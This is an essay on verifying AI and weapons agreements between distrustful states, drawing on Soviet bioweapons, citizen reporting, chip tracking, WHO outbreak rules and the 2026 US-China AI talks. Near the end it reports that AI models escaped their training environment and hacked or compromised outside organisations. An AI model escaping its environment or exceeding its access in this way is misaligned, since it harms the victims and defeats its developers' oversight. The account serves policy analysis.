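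A promise to limit a weapon also differs from a threat because a leader can break the promise in secret. Voters can't punish a breach they don't know about, and the officials who do know may have approved it. Audience costs therefore do little to deter secret cheating unless someone can expose it.

China is a one-party state, but it has moved towards personal rule since Weeks's data end, so its leaders' commitments may be less believable than her results would suggest. It abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and in October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission, headed by Xi Jinping, that controls the armed forces. The harder it is for colleagues to remove Xi, the less other governments can infer from his public promises.

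### Which autocracies keep their agreements

Research on treaties also finds large differences between autocracies. Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, modelled signing and complying as linked decisions and compared several kinds of autocracy with democracies. Under what she calls bossism, where one person dominates a ruling party, states were more likely than democracies to enter agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other autocracies differed little or not at all from democracies.

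Chyzh also found that governments of every kind were more likely to sign agreements with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply with them. Governments may sign such agreements without expecting much from them. A good compliance record can also mislead. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that compliance is often high because treaties require little that governments would not have done anyway. A government that keeps easy agreements might still break one that froze its most valuable AI projects.

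Some governments sign treaties they plan to violate. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2011) tries to explain why governments that torture heavily join a treaty against it. The convention obliges its members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers, which makes losing power more dangerous for a leader whose government tortures. British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in 1998 partly on this basis. In Hollyer and Rosendorff's model, a government that signs and then keeps torturing shows its opponents that it will use any means to stay in office.

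The model predicts that heavy torturers are more likely to sign, and that governments which sign face less opposition and stay in power longer. In data on authoritarian governments, Hollyer and Rosendorff found support for the predictions about opposition and survival. But governments that already felt secure may have been more willing to sign. In 2008, the political scientist James Vreeland had proposed another explanation for why heavy torturers sign. He argued that dictatorships that allow several parties torture more because they face more open opposition, and sign more because those parties press for concessions.

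Neither explanation applies easily to weapons. Continued torture intimidates opponents only if they know about it, while a secret weapons programme is meant to stay unknown. Signing a treaty may instead help hide the programme by making other governments less suspicious.

*Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, by Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, describes a newer experiment with officials who carry out treaties. The researchers planned to show imaginary treaties to about 2,000 senior officials in ten democracies and autocracies. The treaties would differ in their subject, the values they represent, how they are enforced and which other states comply. The researchers expected officials in democracies to favour compliance more, especially with treaties on political reform. They expected a smaller gap for technical agreements that leave states more autonomy. Such a result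 would be encouraging for a narrow agreement on AI safety.

The experiment has no published result yet. In January 2026, Schmid's CV (2026) still listed it as work in progress, with only an analysis plan available. Even a clear result would show only what officials prefer, and their governments may overrule them.

### Democracies that leave

Closed states have reason to doubt democracies' promises too. Stockholm University's *Research project Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation (DEMCOOP)* describes how several democracies have reduced their support for international organisations while autocracies have increased theirs. Democracies have also left individual agreements.

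- The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required.
- Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, when it was far from meeting its target.
- The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.
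- Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026, because they feared a Russian attack.

All these governments announced what they were doing, so the other parties could respond at once. Iran began openly exceeding its limits in 2019. Leaving openly is less dangerous than cheating in secret, but it still makes agreement harder, because a government that gives something up today may get nothing in return after the next American election, and better inspections would not remove that risk.

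### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme and hid much of it in a network of institutes called Biopreparat. Its scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and prepared smallpox virus as a weapon. According to Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, a plant he once ran in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime operation.

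The armed forces had their own laboratories, including Compound 19 in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in the Ural mountains. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from the compound into the air. Alibek later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. People living and working downwind began to fall ill within days, and at least 66 died.

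Officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, some of it sold illegally. They warned the public about such meat, confiscated supplies of it and had stray dogs shot. Health workers vaccinated tens of thousands of people. The KGB seized hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid some of their notes and tissue samples.

A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported the outbreak that autumn, and in March 1980 the American government asked for an explanation. The Soviet government repeated the story about meat, which was plausible because anthrax did occur in the region's livestock. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, thought the story might well be true. The convention provided no inspectors to check it. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, but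 the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The first insider known to have given foreign governments a detailed account of the programme was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. British and American experts visited four of the institutes in January 1991. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms and denied doing any work on weapons. But at Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, a technician told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox virus. The Soviet Union had said it held the virus only in Moscow.

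Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, became president of Russia in 1991. In early 1992 he acknowledged that the weapons programme had continued after the Soviet Union joined the convention. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted that the outbreak had a military cause.

Meselson and six co-authors published a study of the outbreak in *Science* in 1994. They had visited the city in 1992 and 1993, when people could speak more freely. They did not have the hospital records, so they relied on an official list of the dead, gravestones, and interviews with survivors and victims' families. They mapped where each person was during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Sheep and cows had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and airport records showed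 that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

People who had eaten bad meat would have been spread across the city. Abramova and Grinberg's samples also showed that victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson and his co-authors estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, perhaps only a few milligrams.

The leak alone would not have proved a breach, because the convention allows small quantities of germs for defence work. The outside world heard of the outbreak within about six months but did not learn its cause for 13 years. The wider programme stayed hidden for about 16 years. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, a 12-year lag was already long enough that only a deal favouring the closed state would hold. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its biological sites, but it never opened the main military ones, and the visits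 stopped in the mid-1990s.

### Why the convention still has no inspections

An early British draft would have let the UN investigate suspected breaches, but the final text left this out. A ban that nobody could check seemed acceptable because the United States had already given up its own programme and many officials thought germs were of little use in war.

From 1995 to 2001 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying that it would not catch determined cheats and that inspections might expose commercial secrets and biodefence work. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits. Other countries, including China and Iran, disputed parts of the text, but the American refusal ended the talks.

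The technical objection was serious, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and workers can clean them before inspectors arrive. But even imperfect inspections would have been useful, since they would have forced a cheating state to hide more and risk more contradictions.

Six weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and set up a small germ factory in Nevada. The government said both projects were defensive and legal, though some arms control experts thought the bomb violated the convention. Journalists exposed this work, but a similar Soviet project would probably have stayed secret. The episode also shows why an open state might not want inspectors.

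In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Such a system could compare trade records or scientific papers, but it would still need reliable information from inside laboratories.

### Citizens as inspectors

Societal verification means that citizens and scientists report breaches by their own state. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested something like it in 1946, and several Americans developed the idea in the 1950s. Seymour Melman, an engineering professor, pointed out that a large secret weapons programme needs many people. He thought a leak from any one of them would be enough to frustrate it (Bansak 2012).

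His contemporaries worked out the legal details. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed that anyone who knew of a breach should have to report it to a UN inspection service. Their plan would forbid states to punish informants and would let the UN offer rewards and asylum for their families. Lewis Bohn, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, wanted every participating state to make it a crime to hide a breach. A government that failed to publicise this law would be violating the treaty. Szilard suggested a million-dollar reward, paid by the accused government.

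Interest in societal verification faded in the 1960s as the Cold War worsened and satellites offered another way to check. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the atomic bomb project in 1944, revived the idea after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that inspections 90 to 95 percent effective might be enough for most weapons. But in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, even a few hidden bombs would give their owner great power, so people would have to report what instruments missed.

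Rotblat wanted the treaty to make reporting a right and a duty under national law. He also wanted scientists to watch for colleagues who changed jobs or stopped publishing. Watching for missing publications can work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

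Rotblat cited a 1958 poll in six countries, including the United States and Britain. In every country, a clear majority wanted citizens to have a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half said they would do so themselves. Across the whole survey, 84 percent of scientists and engineers were willing, compared with 69 percent of other people. However, scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 percent of the samples, and people who told a pollster they would report their government might not actually do it.

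All six countries were democracies, and Rotblat conceded that most people expected citizen reporting to fail elsewhere. He replied with the example of Iraq, then under Saddam Hussein. If Iraq refused to join the treaty, he argued, other states would take this as a sign that it wanted nuclear weapons, and would impose sanctions and control its imports. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier. A few honest reports would then be enough to start an investigation.

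Iraq soon provided a partial test. After the Gulf War of 1991 the UN sent inspectors, and in 1994 it opened a monitoring centre in Baghdad, but Iraq still denied having made biological weapons. In 1995 the inspectors used foreign suppliers' records to show that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of material for growing bacteria in a single year, when its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had put the germs into bombs and missiles. Kamel returned the following February after Saddam promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days.

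The monitoring centre did not make ordinary Iraqis feel safe enough to report. Trade records gave the inspectors their best evidence, and the most important informant spoke only after leaving the country. Iraq never had a law requiring such reports, so this is an incomplete test of citizen reporting, but it's hard to see how such a law would have protected anyone from Saddam.

The Soviet case shows how much the chance of a report depends on the danger to each person who might speak. Suppose that 1,000 people understood the purpose of the biological programme, and that each had a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government. Over 15 years, we would expect three reports, and the chance of none would be only 5 percent. Since no detailed report is known from that period, the true chance per person was probably lower. If a secret AI project had 200 informed staff who were equally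 afraid, the chance of a report within a year would be about 4 percent. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of speaking that year, the chance of a report would be about 87 percent.

Rotblat also said that even closed states have scientists with a conscience. Abramova and Grinberg were two such scientists, and they saved evidence at great personal risk. But they could publish it only after the Soviet Union collapsed, too late for other states to respond.

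Informants can also lie. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American government used his story to justify the 2003 invasion. He later admitted he had made it up. Rotblat had suggested ignoring anonymous reports and punishing deliberate lies, though both rules would also discourage honest informants who are afraid.

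Governments have been reluctant to write the idea into law. Supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause" during negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but states did not agree to it, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023). Private researchers now do some of this work from abroad. In 2021 a team in California found about 120 new missile silos in western China on commercial satellite photographs. Most such groups are in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to study the countries their own governments already distrust.

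### What can be checked without free speech

Some breaches leave traces outside a censor's control. A worldwide network of seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton. Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors used neutron detectors to check that Soviet missile canisters held permitted missiles rather than a banned type with three warheads.

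These methods depend on physical measurements that experts on both sides can accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Most proposals for checking an AI agreement therefore focus on chips, which inspectors can count.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find by satellite. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. These estimates come from a single public study and assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

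Whether the smaller sites matter depends on how much computing an agreement allows. At 40 percent of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ calculations in about a month. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow no more than that for training a model, so a state could break it using a site too small for satellites to identify. The same site would need more than 80 years to perform 10²⁷ calculations, the limit in two looser proposals. But developers are learning to train one model across several sites, and better methods reduce the computing power they need.

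Chip accounting avoids some of this difficulty by starting at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. This would not account for chips that had already disappeared, and it would become harder if China learned to make large numbers of advanced chips in factories that foreigners could not enter.

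A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide system would cost less than $1 million over several years. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

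Inspectors can visit declared data centres and compare serial numbers with sales records, as American officials already do to enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an alleged attempt to deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of company representatives at the site against those the company submitted in advance, test whether the machines work and look for altered labels.

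Establishing what chips are doing is much harder. Software has recognised AI training from power use and other signals with 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result, but they would need a computer that both sides trusted with their secrets. A meter built into each chip could count its calculations, but Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

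| Method | What it could show | State of development | Does it need people who are free to speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Large data centres | In use | No |
| Sales and shipping records | Who bought chips | In use, but easy to forge | No |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are present | In use for export controls | No, though staff may deceive inspectors |
| Register of new chips | Whether chips go missing | Proposed; possible soon | No |
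| Timed location checks | Whether chips have moved far | Proposed; possible soon | No |
| Repeating declared training runs | Whether the declaration was true | Needs research | No |
| Meters inside chips | How much computing took place | Needs research | No |
| Interviews with staff | Hidden sites, and the purpose of the work | In use for other weapons | Partly |
| Whistleblower channels | Hidden sites and secret plans | In use in some countries; no international channel for AI | Yes |

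No international agreement yet uses these methods to limit frontier AI. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin at once if governments wanted them, but that most of the technical methods need years of work. Ansari rated 20 methods and reached a similar conclusion, also finding that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed.

### What instruments miss

Instruments are least useful for finding small hidden sites and for determining what the sites' owners intend. Proposals for AI verification often rely on people for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that a data centre needs equipment sellers and cooling technicians as well as researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Scher and Thiergart call interviews and whistleblower programmes "likely to be effective" because they have worked for other agreements.

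That confidence seems too high for a closed state. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they had the right to question scientists in private. Most of the scientists they approached refused to speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. The UN could also have taken them and their families abroad for interviews, but it had not done so by the time the war began in March 2003.

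An interview can help even if the person doesn't want to report anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that staff may reveal a breach by accident, as the technician at Vector apparently did. It suggests limiting questions to an agreed subject so that inspectors don't collect other secrets. Inspectors could also ask several engineers the same question separately and compare their answers with electricity records, which would make a false story harder to maintain. Spying doesn't need the other government's permission, but its sources take even greater risks.

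There may also be fewer possible informants as AI systems do more of the research. Scher and Thiergart suggest building systems that refuse to help break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government that controlled its own model could also retrain it to help, so inspectors would have to check which version its laboratories were using.

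## Routes that need little agreement on values

States that distrust each other and keep their laboratories closed can still adopt the same rule if each has its own reason to want it. In a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. One of his examples was protecting endangered species. Some people think humans have a duty to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. All of them can support the same law without settling who is right or giving up a basic belief.

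Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people agree on an abstract principle but not on what it requires. A constitution may guarantee free speech without defining it and leave the hard cases to judges. States seldom have a court that can settle such cases for them. A promise to telephone a rival after an accident should therefore cause fewer quarrels than a promise to keep AI "under human control".

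Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI researchers, rather than governments, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Some researchers worked on present harms, such as biased software, and others on long-term dangers, such as losing control of very capable systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could campaign for some of the same policies while keeping their separate reasons. For example, a rule that developers must test systems before release could serve both groups' aims.

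The idea is harder to apply to states, because one state's gain may threaten another's security. An incompletely theorised agreement means states don't have to agree on reasons, but in Fearon's terms it does not reduce what they gain by cheating. It therefore works best for measures that place little burden on states and that offer little gain from cheating, such as shared scientific assessments, accident reports and narrow pledges.

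### Pugwash and the test ban

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They included Americans, Soviets and one Chinese physicist, all attending as private individuals. They agreed that the nuclear tests of the previous six years would cause about 100,000 extra cases of leukaemia and bone cancer over the next 30 years, though the true number might be several times larger or smaller. Scientists from rival countries could agree on this because they used the same measurements and medical research.

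Agreement of this kind can break down when the evidence changes. In 1958, at an official conference in Geneva, experts from both blocs designed a worldwide network of about 170 land stations to detect secret nuclear tests. They thought it could identify underground explosions as small as about five kilotons. New American data soon suggested that it would perform worse, and Soviet negotiators suspected the Americans of changing the science to suit their policy.

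At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, called "black boxes". A country would host them on its territory but could not tamper with them unnoticed. In December Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept three black boxes and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests failed. The treaty of August 1963 did not ban underground tests, so it did not need black boxes.

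The scientists got a technical idea to both leaders within three months, but the idea did not produce the treaty. Matthew Evangelista, who has studied these contacts in detail, thinks they had more influence on the 1972 limit on missile defences. American scientists had spent years persuading Soviet colleagues that such defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet government also had reason to fear the cost of competing.

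The Soviet participants in the Pugwash meetings were not free to say what they liked. The Academy of Sciences chose them with the party's approval, and weapons designers such as Sakharov could not travel abroad. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee said the meetings served Soviet propaganda. But official approval made the Soviet scientists useful, because their leaders would listen to them when they got home. They were much less useful as a source of secrets. No Soviet participant is known to have revealed the Soviet germ programme at Pugwash's many meetings on biological weapons.

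### Panels and dialogues on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety follow the Pugwash model, bringing together Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Western ones such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each of the four meetings between October 2023 and July 2025 ended with a joint statement.

| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | More spending on safety research; registration and audits of the most capable models |
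| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and international research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety before deployment; red lines that other countries can check |

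These are detailed proposals from people in rival countries, and some of the Chinese participants helped found CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety association. But the participants cannot commit their governments, and nobody has shown that the meetings caused either government to adopt a rule.

The UN General Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, no more than two from any one country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They are to summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the findings, and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United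 States and Paraguay, voted against.

Chatham House, a British research institute, doubts that these bodies can do much, because the UN generally cannot overrule governments on technology. It also warns that seeking consensus may reduce any text to what the least willing member will accept. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His call suggests that the panel and the dialogue had not yet produced one.

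Chinese scientists can warn about the technology in such meetings, as they do at home. It would be much riskier for them to report that a particular Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, or that the army was ignoring its own safety rules. Taking part in a personal capacity does not protect a scientist from an employer or the police. Western scientists face similar but weaker limits if they work on secret projects or have signed contracts with AI companies.

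A panel that includes scientists from closed states can therefore be reliable on how a danger works while knowing little about who is creating it. Its conclusions are most trustworthy when members in other countries can repeat the experiments, and less trustworthy when governments edit the text. In April 2014, government representatives reviewing a summary by the UN's climate panel removed charts scientists had prepared that grouped countries' emissions by income.

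### Waiting for a government to report

Accident reporting requires states to share facts about particular events. The Soviet government hid the Chernobyl explosion, and within five months of the explosion states agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect in October 1986. The Soviet Union supported the convention because it wanted to repair its reputation, while neighbouring countries wanted warnings, so both could accept the same text.

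The convention applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety. The country responsible must immediately tell the states at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, what happened, where and when. It must then supply details that help them protect people, such as the likely cause, the amount released and the weather. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may do so voluntarily.

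This design is weak because it relies on the government that had the accident to report it. In early October 2017, instruments across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. The agency asked dozens of governments whether they were the source, and none said yes. In 2019 a large team of European scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals and concluded that it probably came from Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied any accident there. The levels over the rest of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could also argue that the duty to report never applied.

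Getting countries to share information about military accidents is harder still. In August 2019, an explosion during a weapons test on Russia's White Sea coast killed at least five nuclear specialists. Within days, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending radiation data to an international network. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary.

### Letting others raise the alarm

When SARS appeared in China in late 2002, the International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report it. The 2005 regulations, in force since 2007, cover any event that might become an international health emergency. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing such an event, but the regulations do not depend on the government alone for this information.

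They also let the WHO act on reports from other sources, such as doctors, newspapers and laboratories abroad. The procedure has four steps.

1. The WHO assesses the report and asks the government concerned to confirm or deny it. It may keep the source's name confidential if there is good reason.
2. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours.
3. If the government refuses an offer to work together, the WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough.
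4. The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency, after consulting experts and the government, even if the government objects.

This suits closed states better because it changes what a government gains by staying silent. Suppose that admitting an accident would do a government 10 units of harm, through lost trade and embarrassment, and that being caught hiding it would do 25. Hiding it is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure is below 40 percent. A system that accepts outside reports may raise that chance enough to make honesty the better choice, while one that waits for the government to report does not raise it. Frightened officials also get an excuse to speak, since answering a question from the WHO looks less disloyal than volunteering bad news.

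The WHO has estimated that more than 60 percent of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. In September 2019 it heard unofficially that a woman in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, had died of suspected Ebola. Tanzania's government, which had tightened its control of the press, denied having any cases but did not supply the details the WHO asked for, and the WHO said publicly that it had not received them. No outbreak followed, and outsiders never learned what had killed her.

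In January 2025 the WHO announced a suspected outbreak of Marburg virus, which is similar to Ebola, in north-west Tanzania. The health minister said that tests had not found the virus. Six days after the WHO's announcement, Tanzania's president confirmed a case while standing beside the WHO's director-general. Publicity alone may not explain the change, but the government could have stayed silent much more easily if no one else had been able to report the outbreak.

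The early weeks of COVID-19 show the reach and limits of this power. The WHO noticed the outbreak within a day of the first public notice and asked China about it on 1 January 2020. China replied on 3 January, about a day late. But the regulations gave the WHO no right to enter the country, question doctors or see laboratory results, and an international mission began work there only in mid-February. Outside reports had revealed the outbreak but not whether people were infecting one another, which other governments most needed to know. North Korea is an even harder case, because it reported no outbreak until May 2022 and the WHO had almost no independent sources there.

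Other countries can weaken the system too. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the omicron variant, and within days many governments banned flights from southern Africa. If such bans raised a country's loss from reporting honestly from 10 to 20 in the example, it would expect to lose less by hiding the outbreak unless the chance of exposure were above 80 percent.

Even so, the health regulations have the better record with closed states. They depend on witnesses, which AI accidents sometimes have. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. A victim can report such an attack even if the developer stays silent,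 but a failure that stays inside a closed laboratory has no outside witness. No international body yet has the WHO's power to receive such reports and demand an answer from the government concerned.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 looks more like the nuclear convention than the health regulations, because each government decides what to tell the other. It came out of several months of meetings. During a summit in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He added that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI.

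In September, Chinese and US officials held a dialogue on AI during trade talks, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling this the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations. The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

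The state visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced two commitments that both governments put in writing, although they used different names for the subject. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two commitments but called the subject artificial intelligence, even though the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

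Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign ministry also said that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

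The American government soon set a limit on the dialogue when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### The Shenzhen meeting in November

Bessent described the plans again in a speech shortly before the leaders' next meeting. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

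Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the summit he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) adds that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. Three days before the meeting, Trump's government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

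The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in full. His wording is ambiguous because he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might break the first version of the pledge but not the second.

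In the Chinese account, reported in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The account doesn't mention a military pledge or use the phrase "minimum guardrails". That phrase appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which doesn't attribute it to any named official.

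| Reported commitment | American account | Chinese account | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | In the White House fact sheet | Confirmed by the foreign ministry and state media | When officials will next meet |
| Incident channel | In the same fact sheet | Confirmed by the foreign ministry and state media | What counts as an incident and who will staff the channel |
| Talks on testing models before release | Bessent's expectation | Not in the public summary | Whether China has agreed to discuss it |
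| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview | General call for human control of AI | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |
| "Minimum guardrails" | No named official | Not in the published account | What the phrase means and who used it |

Officials held at least one dialogue on AI in 2026, at the September trade talks, but it is unclear whether the promised November round took place. By 17 November neither government had announced a date for it. Two days later the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, along with many other subjects, but this was not the working meeting they had promised. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

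The military pledge has a precedent from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts. The 2026 pledge would cover much more, but so far the evidence for it is weaker. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

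### Whether small pledges crowd out real limits

Critics can point to the 1963 test ban as a warning about narrow agreements. Once testing moved underground, fallout and public pressure both declined, but the arms race went on. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

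Something similar could happen with AI. In autumn 2026, Americans were alarmed about companies losing control of their own systems. A promise that people will approve military strikes does nothing about that danger, though it may reassure voters. Both governments could also make the promise without giving up much, since neither has said that it wants machines to launch major attacks on their own, and no outsider could tell whether a human had really made a decision. Kratsios's remark also supports the critics, because he presented dialogue as acceptable only if it did not lead to international rules.

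But the charge assumes that the pledges displaced a limit governments might otherwise have accepted. Chatham House thinks no such limit is within reach, arguing that the United States has no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty and that China cannot accept inspections of confidential models and training methods. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), likewise thought that competition between the two countries made it very hard for them to take aggressive action together. On this view, governments in 2026 could realistically have reached only a weak agreement or none.

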